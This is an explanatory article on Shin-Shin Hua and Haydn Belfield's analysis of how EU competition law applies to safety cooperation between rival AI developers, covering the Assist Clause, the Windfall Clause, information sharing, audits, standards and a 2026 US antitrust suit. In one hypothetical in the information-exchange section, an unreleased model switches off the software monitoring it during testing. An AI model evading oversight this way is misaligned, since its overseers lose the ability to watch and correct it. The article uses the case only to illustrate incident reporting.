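# Shin-Shin Hua's recommendations for reconciling antitrust with AI safety cooperation

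## What competition law forbids and what Hua and Belfield set out to do

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, protects rivalry between companies. It rests on the view that companies charge less, make better products and innovate more when they have to compete for customers. One of its central rules forbids competitors to make agreements that reduce this rivalry. Researchers who study the risks of AI have proposed agreements between competing developers, for example to share safety information or follow common standards. Some of these proposals come close to what the rule forbids.

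In *AI & Antitrust* (Yale Journal of Law & Technology, 2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield tested fourteen forms of cooperation against European Union competition law and suggested how companies could structure them lawfully. Hua is a competition lawyer who had practised at Cleary Gottlieb and then at British Telecom, and was a research affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Belfield was a research associate at CSER and had earlier been a researcher in the British parliament.

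### Why researchers want rivals to cooperate

The case for cooperation starts from the race to build very advanced AI. The first company to succeed could gain extreme wealth and power, so each has a reason to put its researchers' time and money into getting there first, and too little into making the system safe. A company that slows down on its own may just fall behind. Hua and Belfield argue that safety failures could be far more catastrophic than today's accidents if they occur in "transformative AI", meaning systems that together could change the economy and society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also describes commercial pressure that could produce a race to the bottom on safety, and adds that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from demonstrably beneficial cooperation.

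This is an argument from incentives. Hua and Belfield give two reasons to think cooperation is feasible, though they did not set out to estimate how likely companies are to cooperate. First, governments and the public expect responsible AI, so a company that falls short can suffer commercially. They cite the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data as an example. Second, some forms of cooperation, such as sharing incident reports or setting industry safety benchmarks, benefit every participant.

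The first reason creates a difficulty. If responsible development is "an essential competitive parameter", as Hua and Belfield put it, then companies that agree about safety are agreeing about something on which they compete, and competition law covers such agreements. The second reason doesn't apply to everything on their list. The Windfall Clause would have a company give away part of its profits above a very high threshold, and the Assist Clause would have it stop competing and help a rival that is closer to success. Hua and Belfield accept that these are large sacrifices and justify them by the extreme risks of advanced AI.

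### The prohibition in Article 101(1)

An agreement or similar arrangement between undertakings breaches Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union only if it is capable of affecting trade between EU member states and appreciably restricts competition, by its object or its effect.

An undertaking is any person or body that engages in economic activity, which means offering goods or services on a market. A non-profit counts if private companies provide, or could provide, the same kind of service. Hua and Belfield think EU law would probably treat an association such as the Partnership on AI, whose members include large technology companies, as an undertaking. The prohibition applies only where at least two independent undertakings are involved, so Article 101(1) does not cover agreements between a parent company and its subsidiary, or decisions that a company takes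 truly alone.

"Agreement" has a much wider meaning here than in contract law. It means a meeting of minds about how the parties will behave. Courts and the European Commission, the EU's main competition enforcer, have treated gentlemen's agreements, simple understandings and "protocols" as agreements. Partial and conditional deals made before a final text count too. Companies without an agreement even in this loose sense may still have engaged in a "concerted practice", in which they "knowingly substitute practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition", in the words of the EU's Court of Justice.

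An agreement can breach competition law even if the parties never carry it out. In a case about a candle wax cartel, the EU's General Court held that the Commission had to show only a common will to fix prices, not that anybody had raised a price or could have. This matters for AI because some of the proposals are promises about a distant future. Two developers that agree today on what they will do when transformative AI is near could be in breach today, even if that moment never comes. If it does come and they keep the promise, the Commission can treat this as a second breach or join the two into a single continuous infringement, which affects how long the infringement lasted and therefore the fine.

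AI companies sell across borders, so an effect on trade between member states is seldom hard to show. Most of the argument is about whether an agreement restricts competition. An agreement restricts competition by object if it is harmful enough by its nature that nobody needs to prove its effects. Fixing prices is the standard case. Others are limiting output, paying a competitor to delay a product, and exchanging information that reduces uncertainty about what a competitor will do. Other agreements can still restrict competition by effect, but then the authority has to examine the market and show the harm.

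A lawyer advising an AI company therefore wants above all to keep an agreement out of the "by object" class. This is harder for agreements between competitors, which the law calls horizontal, than for agreements between a supplier and its reseller. When one competitor raises its prices, the other tends to gain, so both have an interest in competing less, whereas a reseller wants its supplier's prices low. Most of the cooperation that AI researchers discuss is horizontal.

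Competition lawyers usually define a market by asking which products customers would accept as substitutes, but they cannot ask this about a system still in the laboratory. Hua and Belfield point out that an analysis under Article 101(1) does not always need a market definition, and they define a market only where the particular agreement requires it.

### The exemption in Article 101(3)

An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful under Article 101(3) if it meets all of these conditions:

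- It contributes to improving the production or distribution of goods, or to technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
- The parties do not gain the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

The companies bear the burden of proving what the benefits are, how likely and how large they are, how and when they will arrive, and that they flow directly from the agreement. In one of the paper's examples of useful cooperation, companies pool their research on image recognition for crop diseases. Their case is good if one knows plant disease and the other knows computer vision, but much weaker if both have the same skills, because such gains usually come from combining different skills. They would also have to explain why neither could have done the work alone,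 and enough competition would have to remain for farmers to benefit. In principle the exemption can also apply to restrictions by object, but companies seldom win that argument easily.

Hua and Belfield treat ethical and safety improvements as benefits that can be weighed against higher prices or lower output. This reading helps AI developers, but they would still need evidence of the benefits. It is harder to show the likelihood and size of the benefit from preventing a catastrophe than to show that a shared method makes a model less biased. The exemption also requires that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits, while a safer route to transformative AI would benefit everybody, whether or not they are customers. The paper itself distinguishes gains for consumers from gains for society at large.

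Companies can sometimes avoid this case-by-case proof through a block exemption, an EU regulation that exempts a class of agreements if they meet set conditions. One such regulation covers joint research and development.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act makes contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade illegal. Courts condemn without further inquiry agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. For other agreements that have a plausible justification, they apply the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against benefits to it. Hua and Belfield compare this rule to Article 101(3).

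### Reach and sanctions

EU law can reach the leading AI companies even though many of them are American or Chinese. The Commission can act against an agreement made abroad if the companies put it into practice in the EU or if it has immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects there. It can also hold a parent company liable for what its EU subsidiary did. Hua and Belfield expect the Commission to have jurisdiction in general, because markets for AI are likely to be global and the large developers have European subsidiaries, but they do not test this for each of the fourteen forms of cooperation. National authorities and courts must also apply Article 101 whenever there is an effect on trade between member states. *EU competition law and the ‘effect on trade’ test*, a Common Market Law Review study of national courts, calls this obligation foundational. Britain, which has left the EU, has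 its own very similar prohibition.

The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover for an intentional or negligent breach. The agreement is also void, so neither party can enforce it. Anyone harmed by the breach can sue for damages, which can far exceed the fine. In a British case against Mastercard, the claimant sought £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers after a Commission decision that had imposed no fine.

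Hua and Belfield seriously consider whether a rich company could pay the fine and keep cooperating if it believed the agreement lowered the risk of disaster. They conclude that it could not, because the Commission can also order the cooperation to stop. If the company ignores the order, the Commission can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it complies. In some circumstances the Commission can also make a company sell assets. It can order conduct to stop during an investigation if it sees a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition.

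It can't count on secrecy either. Customers and competitors can complain, and a developer that has fallen behind has a motive to do so. That developer may even have sat in on the early talks and kept its notes. An investigation is itself a burden, and the one into Google Search lasted eight years, according to the paper.

The enforcement cases that Hua and Belfield cite are good evidence that the Commission will pursue large American technology companies, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat a safety agreement between AI developers. The €4.3 billion fine on Google over Android and the cases against Microsoft, Intel and Qualcomm concerned companies that the Commission accused of abusing a dominant position. None concerned an agreement between rivals, let alone one on safety.

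The paper describes the law as it stood in 2021, and parts of that law may change. The Commission's powers come from Regulation 1/2003, an EU regulation adopted in 2002. In *Effective enforcement of antitrust proceedings* (2025), the consumer organisation BEUC welcomed an announced review of the regulation as a chance to update enforcement for digital markets.

### What the 2021 paper covers

Hua and Belfield assume that competition law should be upheld and that cooperation on AI should succeed. They ask whether a given form of cooperation risks a breach and, if so, what the companies can do about it. Companies can lawfully lower the risk by designing an agreement either to fall outside Article 101(1) or to qualify for the exemption.

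Hua and Belfield sort the fourteen forms of cooperation by when each would take effect. The Assist Clause and the Windfall Clause are meant to take effect when transformative AI is near, though companies would ideally commit to them now. The others, including information exchange, mutual monitoring, standards and mergers, are meant for immediate use.

Hua and Belfield focus on Article 101(1) and agreements between competitors. They largely leave aside the rules on abuse of dominance, mergers and state aid, so an agreement that passes their test could still breach another part of competition law. They also do not assess whether competition law as a whole helps or hinders AI governance.

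Hua and Belfield's advice is for companies considering cooperation and for the researchers who design the proposals. It matters equally to industry bodies such as the Partnership on AI, which the same rules are likely to bind. Hua and Belfield do not ask the authorities for comfort letters, which assure particular companies about a described plan, or for new safe harbours, which would protect conduct within stated limits. A company that follows their advice therefore still relies on its own lawyers' judgement of the risk.

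Hua and Belfield later considered competition law as a means of restraining powerful AI companies. *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), a post on the academic forum Verfassungsblog, discusses when the law is likely to remain effective. Hua and Belfield expect enforcement to be weaker if development is very fast, because a fine that comes years later cannot bring back competitors that have left the market, or if companies have AI capable enough to help them hide a cartel. They expect it to be stronger if computing power is the scarce input, because authorities can measure and divide data centres more easily than talent or data. A companion post, *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), deals with market power in the supply of AI hardware. Its only point about cooperation is that companies can structure an agreement on security features for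 chips so that it raises no competition concern, but a poorly structured one could shut out new entrants. A 2023 workshop paper by Belfield and Hua, also titled *Compute and Antitrust*, recommends that regulators consider computing power when they choose and pursue cases, but makes no recommendation to them on safety cooperation.

The two lines of work are compatible, and Belfield presented them together in a 2022 talk that CSER summarises. A law strong enough to restrain an AI company can also make it wary of talking to its rivals, which is why the 2021 advice is useful. The Assist Clause is meant for the last stretch before transformative AI, when progress may be fast and systems very capable. Hua and Belfield expect enforcement to be weakest under those conditions. But an agreement can be a breach from the day the companies reach it, so they would face the legal risk years earlier, while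 the Commission is still well able to act.

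## Agreements to slow, stop or redirect AI development

The Assist Clause, which OpenAI published in its charter in April 2018, comes closest to what Article 101(1) forbids, because a company that follows it stops competing. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, the company promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

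Hua and Belfield examine separately whether companies break the law by adopting such a clause and whether they break it by carrying the clause out, because a company that adopted the clause lawfully can still break the law when it later provides the help.

### Adopting the clause

OpenAI's Assist Clause is a public statement by one company. If OpenAI decided on it alone, there is no agreement between undertakings and Article 101(1) does not apply. But if other developers published Assist Clauses of their own, the Commission could treat the series of announcements as a way of reaching a common understanding about future conduct, even if the companies never spoke to one another.

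Hua and Belfield cite as precedent a 2016 case about container shipping lines that had publicly announced future price increases. The European Commission saw no direct agreement or covert contact, but thought the announcements could signal each line's intentions and weaken its incentive to compete. This was only the Commission's preliminary view, and it concerned prices. An Assist Clause depends on an event that may never happen, so rivals learn much less from it about what a company will do next year.

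Companies also keep the right to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do. A second developer may therefore read OpenAI's charter, find it convincing and adopt the same policy, as long as it decides independently. Hua and Belfield advise every company to decide alone, and advise OpenAI and any other adopters of the clause not to contact competitors to persuade them to do the same.

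This advice is legally sound, but it makes the clause less useful. One company's promise does little to ease a race between several, and the obvious way to get more promises is to ask for them. Hua and Belfield accept elsewhere in the paper that companies may need to coordinate on the objective to trust one another. They suggest that each company should then at least remain free to decide how to carry out the clause, without discussing the rules for doing so. This lowers the risk that the Commission will treat the promise and its execution as a single continuous infringement, but it does not make the original understanding lawful.

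To join the two, the Commission has to show that the companies shared an overall plan, that each meant to contribute to it, and that each knew of the others' conduct or could have foreseen it and took the risk. If it does, a company can be liable for what the others did while it took part. The Commission can also fine conduct that would otherwise be too old, because the five-year time limit runs from the end of the whole infringement. The time limit matters more here than in most cases because companies may make an Assist Clause promise many years before they have to keep it.

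### Carrying it out

A company that has fallen behind can work with the leader or simply get out of its way. Hua and Belfield prefer the second course where it is possible, because a company that slows its own research without consulting anyone is outside Article 101(1). But a conversation with the leader about when or how to slow down could be enough to bring it back in. The main options compare as follows:

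| What the company behind does | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Sells all or part of itself to the leader | Merger control applies if turnover is high enough. A partial sale usually attracts less scrutiny because the businesses overlap in fewer markets. |
| Forms a joint venture with the leader | Merger control applies if the venture is a lasting, self-standing business. Otherwise Article 101 applies. |
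| Moves researchers to safety work | Lawful if the company decides alone. If it agreed the move with rivals, it can try to justify it by the safety benefits. |
| Dismisses researchers or puts them on leave | Lawful if the company decides alone, but this is hard to show. An agreed closure is also harder to justify, because no useful work replaces what is lost. |
| Gives the leader cheap or free computing power | Not a breach in itself. The risk arises if the gift leaves the giver unable to compete. |

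Most of the legal analysis concerns joint research. The Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors warn that joint research can slow innovation, so that fewer or worse products reach the market, or products arrive later. Such a slowdown would be an unwanted side effect in most industries, but it is part of the Assist Clause's purpose.

The more competition the companies give up, the more serious the antitrust problem. If transformative AI creates a market of its own, the problem is worst when both companies could have built it independently, both are close to launching it, and no other developer is a viable competitor. Little competition is lost if neither could have succeeded alone and each supplies something the other lacks. If transformative AI instead grows out of existing products, the companies' position in today's markets also matters. Hua and Belfield suggest that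 a combined share of roughly 40–50% may start to indicate a problem. They doubt that newcomers would restrain the partners, because entering the market would probably be very expensive.

To reconcile AI safety cooperation with antitrust law, Shin-Shin Hua recommends that companies cooperate as early as possible and leave viable competitors outside the arrangement. Hua also recommends that they combine complementary skills and move the weaker company's staff to related work, such as AI safety, instead of closing its programme.

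Early cooperation is hard to reconcile with a clause whose typical trigger is success within two years, because by then the leader is close to its goal. The legal risk is highest when the leader's partner is close behind, which is also when the race is most dangerous. If the partner is far behind, antitrust law is less of an obstacle, but the partner also poses little threat.

### The block exemption for joint research

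The EU block exemption for research and development spares companies from arguing their case individually. It covers work that the parties do in a joint team, give to a third party, or divide between themselves. Hua and Belfield used the 2010 version.

Competitors whose research could improve or replace existing technology qualify for the exemption only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. The limit applies to their share of both licensing income from the existing technology and sales of products that contain it. If the leader has 18% of each market and its partner has 9%, their combined share is 27% and they cannot use the exemption.

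Parties that pass the market-share test still lose the exemption if they limit output or sales, restrict each other's research in unrelated fields, or eliminate effective competition in innovation. The last could happen if every credible developer of transformative AI joined the leader. The partners with 23% would therefore lose the exemption if they agreed to hold back a product. Where the research creates completely new demand, the exemption lasts for the period of the research and seven years after the product first reaches the market, subject to the same conditions.

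In July 2023, the Commission replaced the 2010 regulation with Regulation 2023/1066. The new regulation keeps the 25% limit and still denies the exemption to agreements that limit output or sales, with some exceptions, so the result in each example is the same. The Commission can also withdraw the exemption from an agreement that does not deserve it.

The main difficulty is the leading company's market share. A company close to building transformative AI is likely to be strong in the technologies that came before it, so Hua and Belfield think the partners might well exceed the limit. The agreement could still be lawful, but the partners would have to defend it under the ordinary rules.

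### Proving that a calmer race is safer

If joint research restricts competition, the companies must meet the four conditions for an individual exemption under Article 101(3). They would claim a more rigorously tested and therefore safer system as the benefit. The Commission accepted an argument of this general kind in 1994, when it exempted a joint venture between the glassmakers Asahi and Saint-Gobain partly because their new car glass would make driving safer.

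The glassmakers could point to a product as the source of the benefit, but AI developers would have to show that less competition leads to more care, and that more care leads to a safer system. Hua and Belfield acknowledge that this argument runs against competition law's presumption that rivalry makes products better, and therefore also safer. Before anyone has built transformative AI, the companies would need evidence that the presumption is wrong for it. They would also have to explain why a milder measure, such as closer monitoring or auditing, would not work as well.

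American case law gives stronger grounds for caution. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional rule that forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because the rule of reason does not allow companies to argue that competition is itself unreasonable. Miles Brundage and colleagues, including Belfield, described the case in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). The society's defence has much the same form as the argument that AI developers should agree to race less because racing makes them careless.

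EU law is somewhat more open. In *Wouters*, the Court of Justice held that a rule of the Dutch bar fell outside the ban on anticompetitive agreements because it could reasonably be considered necessary for the proper practice of law. Hua and Belfield mention this as another possible route, but note that the rule had a public-law character, which a private promise between AI companies lacks.

They also suggest that companies rely on ordinary cost savings instead, which are easier to measure than a lower risk of disaster. Joint research may produce these savings through larger scale or by combining technologies with different strengths. The advice is legally sensible, but it means defending a safety agreement on grounds that have little to do with safety. A company that contributes only its willingness to stop would have no such savings to show.

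Even with good evidence, an agreement would face what Hua and Belfield call a "catch-22", because Article 101(3) never protects an agreement that eliminates competition. An agreement is legally safer when more rivals stay outside it, but it then does less to ease the race. If every serious developer joins, the race ends but the exemption is unavailable.

Hua and Belfield reply that companies should dampen the race significantly while leaving enough competition to satisfy the law. They expect this to happen anyway, because some developers will probably refuse to join. But the law requires those developers to be viable competitors, so the partners would still have rivals to fear. This compromise works only if a race between fewer companies is much safer than a race between many. That may be true, but the paper offers no evidence for it and does not say how many competitors would be enough.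 Hua and Belfield say that careful drafting may not resolve the conflict when the Assist Clause is used late, and they recommend specialist advice.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is easier to reconcile with competition law because it leaves companies free to compete. A company would give money away once its profits passed a threshold, which might be $1 trillion or 1% of the world's economic output. The company could make its promise to a trust that distributes the money. If the trust does not sell goods or services, it is not an undertaking, and Article 101(1) does not apply to the contract.

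Companies may be unwilling to sign unless their rivals do. An understanding that each will sign if the others do, which Hua and Belfield call an "agreement to agree", can fall within Article 101(1). It would restrict competition if the companies then held back sales or innovation to stay under the threshold. Hua and Belfield think the risk is low. They do not expect the Commission to treat the understanding as a restriction by object, so the Commission would need solid evidence of harmful effects, and EU courts have rejected predictions of harm that were based on hypothesis.

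Hua and Belfield recommend tiered payments, so that a company still gains from raising its profit above the threshold. Suppose the rate is 10% and the threshold is $1 trillion. If a company with a profit of $1.05 trillion owes 10% of all its profit, it keeps $945 billion, which is less than if it had stopped at $1 trillion. If it owes 10% only of the excess, it pays $5 billion and keeps $1.045 trillion. Hua and Belfield also suggest that a company write a duty to honour the clause in good faith into its articles of association, so that its directors would breach their duties if they tried to avoid triggering it.

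The safest course is to have no agreement to agree. Hua and Belfield leave to further research the commercial question of whether companies would sign without one.

### Advance notice and publication norms

Some proposals would delay a single release instead of a whole research programme. Under one, a developer would give its rivals a "heads-up" before publishing research or launching a product, so that they could point out dangers. OpenAI called for better communication of this kind after releasing its language model GPT-2 in 2019, because it had been largely unable to find out how far other groups had got in replicating the model.

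Hua and Belfield consider such notice riskier than most exchanges of safety information. Competitors learn what a company is about to do, which is more sensitive than what it did last year, and they could use the notice to agree on a delay. Either could make the arrangement a restriction by object, since an agreement to postpone a launch limits output. The Court of Justice treated an agreement among beef processors to reduce capacity as a restriction by object, although the companies had not fixed any price. If the developers disagree about the danger and nobody promises to wait, there is no agreement to delay, but exchanging plans can still be unlawful.

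Hua and Belfield prefer the alternative of sending the material to an independent body, which reviews it against criteria set in advance. This option also makes the heads-up harder to defend, because Article 101(3) protects only indispensable restrictions. If companies have to defend it, Hua and Belfield advise them to argue that it prevents misuse, not that it increases trust between laboratories, because the second benefit is too speculative.

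Strict publication norms raise a similar problem. A guide that helps researchers assess their own work, or an expert panel that advises on difficult cases, will usually be lawful if it is voluntary. A journal may also set its own policy. But if competitors agree not to publish a certain kind of research or release a certain kind of product, they may again be limiting output by object. The line between dangerous and harmless research is unclear, and a powerful company could try to draw it where it hurts a newcomer.

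Hua and Belfield recommend starting with voluntary guidance on publication. Where some restriction is necessary, companies could remove the most dangerous details from a paper or share it only with authorised readers. These measures keep some of the benefit of publication and are easier to defend as indispensable. Companies would still have to show that the security gain outweighs the lost benefit, which is harder than showing that a standard for fire alarms extends their battery life.

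### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development, and they seek to represent other subscribers across the United States. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged agreement as public.

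The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). That day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly expressed agreement. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories acknowledged competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs say slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

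None of the four companies had responded to a request for comment when Huamani reported on the suit on 19 September. The case was then only a complaint, with a proposed nationwide class.

The suit falls under American law, so an analysis of Article 101 cannot settle it. But the plaintiffs make the same distinction as Hua and Belfield. They accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down, and object only to an agreement to do so. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have done.

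Some of the alleged facts fall on the risky side of that line. An essay urging rivals to slow down together is hard to reconcile with the advice not to persuade competitors, and the same-day replies resemble the answering announcements that could amount to an understanding. But much depends on whether the replies supported a law that would bind everyone or made commitments to rivals about a company's own pace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed a federal framework for safety requirements. He also wrote, as Huamani reports, that OpenAI could start "the work of providing this confidence" before any new law or exemption. This could mean steps OpenAI would take alone or with others.

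Under Hua and Belfield's approach, the important questions would be whether the companies discussed when or how to slow down, and whether any company that did slow down had its own reasons. If the plaintiffs prove an agreement and the companies defend it as a safety measure, the companies will also have to distinguish their case from the engineers' case.

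## Sharing safety information, auditing and setting standards

Rival AI companies can break Article 101(1) just by telling each other their plans, such as when they will release a model. If a laboratory doesn't know when its closest rival will release a model, it has to prepare for an early release. If it learns that nothing will come before the autumn, it can take its time or keep its prices high until then, even though neither company has promised anything. Hua and Belfield add that companies can use such information to police an existing cartel, because it shows who is cheating.

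Antitrust law is concerned with non-public information that reveals strategy, such as prices, costs, capacity, customers, product plans and research results. Much safety information is about research. A laboratory that explains why its model failed may also have to explain how it built the model.

Hua and Belfield used the European Commission's 2011 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which the Commission replaced in July 2023. According to HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023), the Commission rewrote the chapter on information exchange to reflect court rulings and to explain more fully which exchanges restrict competition by object. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), an exchange restricts competition by object if the information is commercially sensitive and can remove uncertainty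 about the timing, extent and details of changes in the companies' conduct. Examples from past cases include exchanges about future prices, production capacity, commercial strategy and, in a 2021 decision on car emissions, future product characteristics that matter to consumers. The safety of a forthcoming AI model could be such a characteristic.

The Commission does not generally regard information as commercially sensitive if it is non-confidential and about technical matters that concern a whole industry, such as standards or health and safety. A warning that a common safety test is unreliable would fit this description, but a report on one company's unreleased model probably would not.

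### Testing an exchange

Hua and Belfield argue that exchanging genuinely public information carries far less risk. Older information is also safer to share. The Commission has generally treated data more than a year old as historic, and Hua and Belfield expect information about AI development to age much faster. Figures combined across companies are safer than figures for a single company.

Hua and Belfield also consider how much of the market the exchange covers. They suggest a threshold of about 10% for the participants' combined share, which the leading laboratories would easily exceed. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines set no fixed figure, and a small share does not excuse a restriction by object. If the exchange does restrict competition, the companies must show under Article 101(3) that it was indispensable to the benefit they claim.

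Suppose three laboratories with a combined 75% of the market agree to report safety failures to one another. During a test, one laboratory's unreleased model switches off the software monitoring it. The laboratory could send its rivals the full file, which describes the training method that may have caused the failure and mentions that the release has moved from March to June. Or it could send the file to an independent body, which would publish a note on the behaviour and a way to detect it, without the laboratory's name, training method or release date.

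| Test | Full file sent to rivals | Note published by an independent body |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information public? | No. | Yes. |
| How old is it? | One week. | A few weeks, but it reveals no plans. |
| Does it identify a company? | Yes. | No, although rivals may guess. |
| How much of the market takes part? | 75%. | 75% contributes, but everyone can read the result. |
| Is every detail needed for safety? | The release date is not. The training method may be. | The body has tried to keep only what others need. |

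The release date is the most dangerous detail in the file, because both rivals learn from it that they have three more months. They cannot excuse themselves by saying they never asked for it, because the Commission presumes that a company uses sensitive information it receives from a competitor unless it publicly distances itself or reports the matter to the authorities. The Commission therefore advises companies to check the agenda before a meeting, consider bringing a competition lawyer, and object at once if somebody reveals too much. If the discussion continues, they should leave and make sure the minutes record why.

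The published note is legally much safer but may be less useful, because other laboratories need to know about the training method if it caused the failure. Hua and Belfield acknowledge that incident reports are probably worthwhile only if they are recent enough to inform current safety work, and that monitoring data are hard to combine because the concern is what a particular company is doing.

Hua recommends that companies share only the minimum that serves the safety purpose and defend it as indispensable. Where a figure means nothing unless it is tied to a company, Hua would ask whether the exchange could achieve its aim with less legal risk. This advice is sensible but hard to follow in the first days after a failure, when engineers do not yet know which detail explains it. They may share details that an authority examining the exchange years later will know were unnecessary.

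Some safety information is also too dangerous to publish. A laboratory that discovers a reliable way to make chatbots give instructions for a weapon, for example, should warn its rivals but not the public. By sharing such information only with each other, the companies lose the easiest legal protection, which is publication.

Companies can also argue that an exchange benefits competition. In the 2023 guidelines, which follow a judgment of that year involving the bank HSBC, the Commission accepts that such benefits can keep an exchange out of the "by object" class. The companies must demonstrate the benefits, link them to the particular exchange, and show that they are large enough to create reasonable doubt about the harm. Better safety might be such a benefit, but the Commission does not discuss AI safety in its treatment of information exchange.

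### Monitoring, red-teaming and other checks

Under mutual monitoring, one AI company would audit another to check that it was not cutting corners. A rival may be one of the few organisations with the necessary expertise, but it may also learn how its competitor's algorithms work. Hua and Belfield doubt that the exemption would usually apply, because a research institute could do the same job with less risk. If only a competitor can do it, they recommend that the companies limit by contract how the auditor may use the information, and share only what the audit requires.

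In red-teaming, friendly attackers look for weaknesses in a system and tell its owner what they find. If the attackers work for a rival, they may have to reveal something about their own technology to explain how they succeeded. Hua and Belfield think companies can manage this risk even without a third party, as long as they share only the minimum, and only with a "clean team". This is a small group of employees who take no part in the company's commercial operations and follow strict confidentiality rules.

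Compute accounting is more sensitive. Each laboratory would record the computing power it used for a major project and share what it learned about measuring that use. Computing power is a main cost of AI research, so the figures could show rivals a laboratory's costs and perhaps its plans. Hua and Belfield see little risk in sharing lessons about measurement, but advise companies to let a third party combine and anonymise the usage figures.

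Combining figures gives limited protection when there are few companies. If two laboratories used an average of 400 units, the one that used 300 can work out that the other used 500. With three laboratories, it would learn only the total for the other two. The Commission gives a similar warning in an example where three companies with 80% of a stable, concentrated market exchange cost data. It suggests that a third party could combine the data, but adds that even combined data might help so few companies to coordinate.

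Laboratories could also build trust by lending each other researchers. Hua and Belfield consider this within a lawful joint research project, where the exchange of information may count as an "ancillary restraint" and fall outside Article 101(1). The exchange must be directly related to the project and no wider or longer than necessary. The project must be impossible without it, not just more difficult. If the laboratories meet these conditions, they do not have to weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

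The two companies would need contracts that restrict them and the visiting researcher to using the information for safety work. Hua and Belfield also recommend training the researcher in competition law and seating them with a safety team, away from sales, marketing and commercial strategy. But they doubt these measures can stop every leak between people who work together each day. They suggest that a body such as the Partnership on AI could send in its own staff instead and publish regular "trust reports" on the laboratories.

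Bounties for finding bias or safety faults are the easiest of these schemes to defend. A person who finds a fault in open-source software and reports it reveals nothing sensitive. A problem can arise if the finder works for an actual or potential competitor and explains how their employer's system exposed the fault. Hua and Belfield think the exemption may cover even this disclosure, because the information is not highly strategic and the owner needs it to fix the fault.

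### Why an independent auditor is safer

An independent auditor can examine sensitive material without any rival seeing it. Hua and Belfield therefore prefer this arrangement for most checks, on three conditions:

- The auditor must operate independently of the laboratories, although they may fund it.
- Every laboratory must be able to request an audit.
- The auditor must not pass sensitive information to other laboratories unless it has combined or anonymised it.

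The second condition matters because customers may come to expect an audit certificate. A newcomer that could not get one would then struggle to compete. If only members of an association can be audited, its admission rules must be objective, clear and the same for everyone.

The case of AC-Treuhand shows why the third condition matters. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, helped producers of organic peroxides, a group of industrial chemicals, run a cartel. Although it did not sell the chemicals itself, the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the Commission's finding in 2008 that it had broken competition law. In a later case against the same firm, in 2015, the Court of Justice held that the prohibition also applies to companies not active on the affected market.

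Laboratories that shared release plans through an auditor would not be immune from liability, and the auditor could be liable too. The European Commission would hold the laboratory that supplied the plans liable if it had agreed to the auditor passing them on, or could reasonably have foreseen this and accepted the risk. The laboratory would not be liable if the auditor leaked the plans without its knowledge and it had no reason to expect this. AC-Treuhand knowingly served a cartel, so its case gives an honest safety auditor little reason to fear liability for ordinary work.

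Hua and Belfield repeatedly suggest the Partnership on AI as the third party, but a research institute that sells nothing in the AI market would be a safer choice. Companies sit on the Partnership's executive committee, and when a trade association circulates sensitive information, EU law treats this as an exchange between its members.

### Standards for benchmarks, audit trails and secure enclaves

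Standards usually raise fewer antitrust problems than exchanges of information, because they help customers compare products. Hua and Belfield discuss benchmarks, which typically combine test data with a performance target, and audit trails, which are traceable records of how a system operates and perhaps how its developers designed and tested it. They also discuss secure enclaves, which use hardware and software to isolate a running program from the rest of a computer.

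A voluntary standard that competes with several others will generally fall outside Article 101(1). If one standard may come to dominate, it will still usually be lawful if it meets these conditions:

- Companies remain free to develop other standards, or products that do not comply.
- All competitors in the affected markets can take part fairly in choosing the standard.
- The procedure is open and transparent, with objective and non-discriminatory voting rules.
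- Everyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A standard that fails one of these conditions is not automatically unlawful, but the companies have to assess its effects and may need the exemption. For instance, an audit-trail standard that allowed only one brand of software would discriminate against companies that had invested in an equally good alternative. An agreement on secure enclaves between an AI developer and a chip maker rarely causes concern, because their products complement each other. If AI developers agree with each other on how to use the enclaves, they are setting a standard as competitors, so the conditions apply.

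Companies' freedom to depart from a standard limits what the industry can achieve on safety. A safety standard does the most good if the least careful company also follows it, but that company may be the one that declines. The European Commission treats it as a restriction by object if a manufacturers' association sets a standard and pressures outsiders not to sell products that do not comply. Laboratories can therefore publish a test for dangerous behaviour and invite everyone to use it, but joining forces against a rival that refused would be very risky, so it is up to governments to make the test compulsory.

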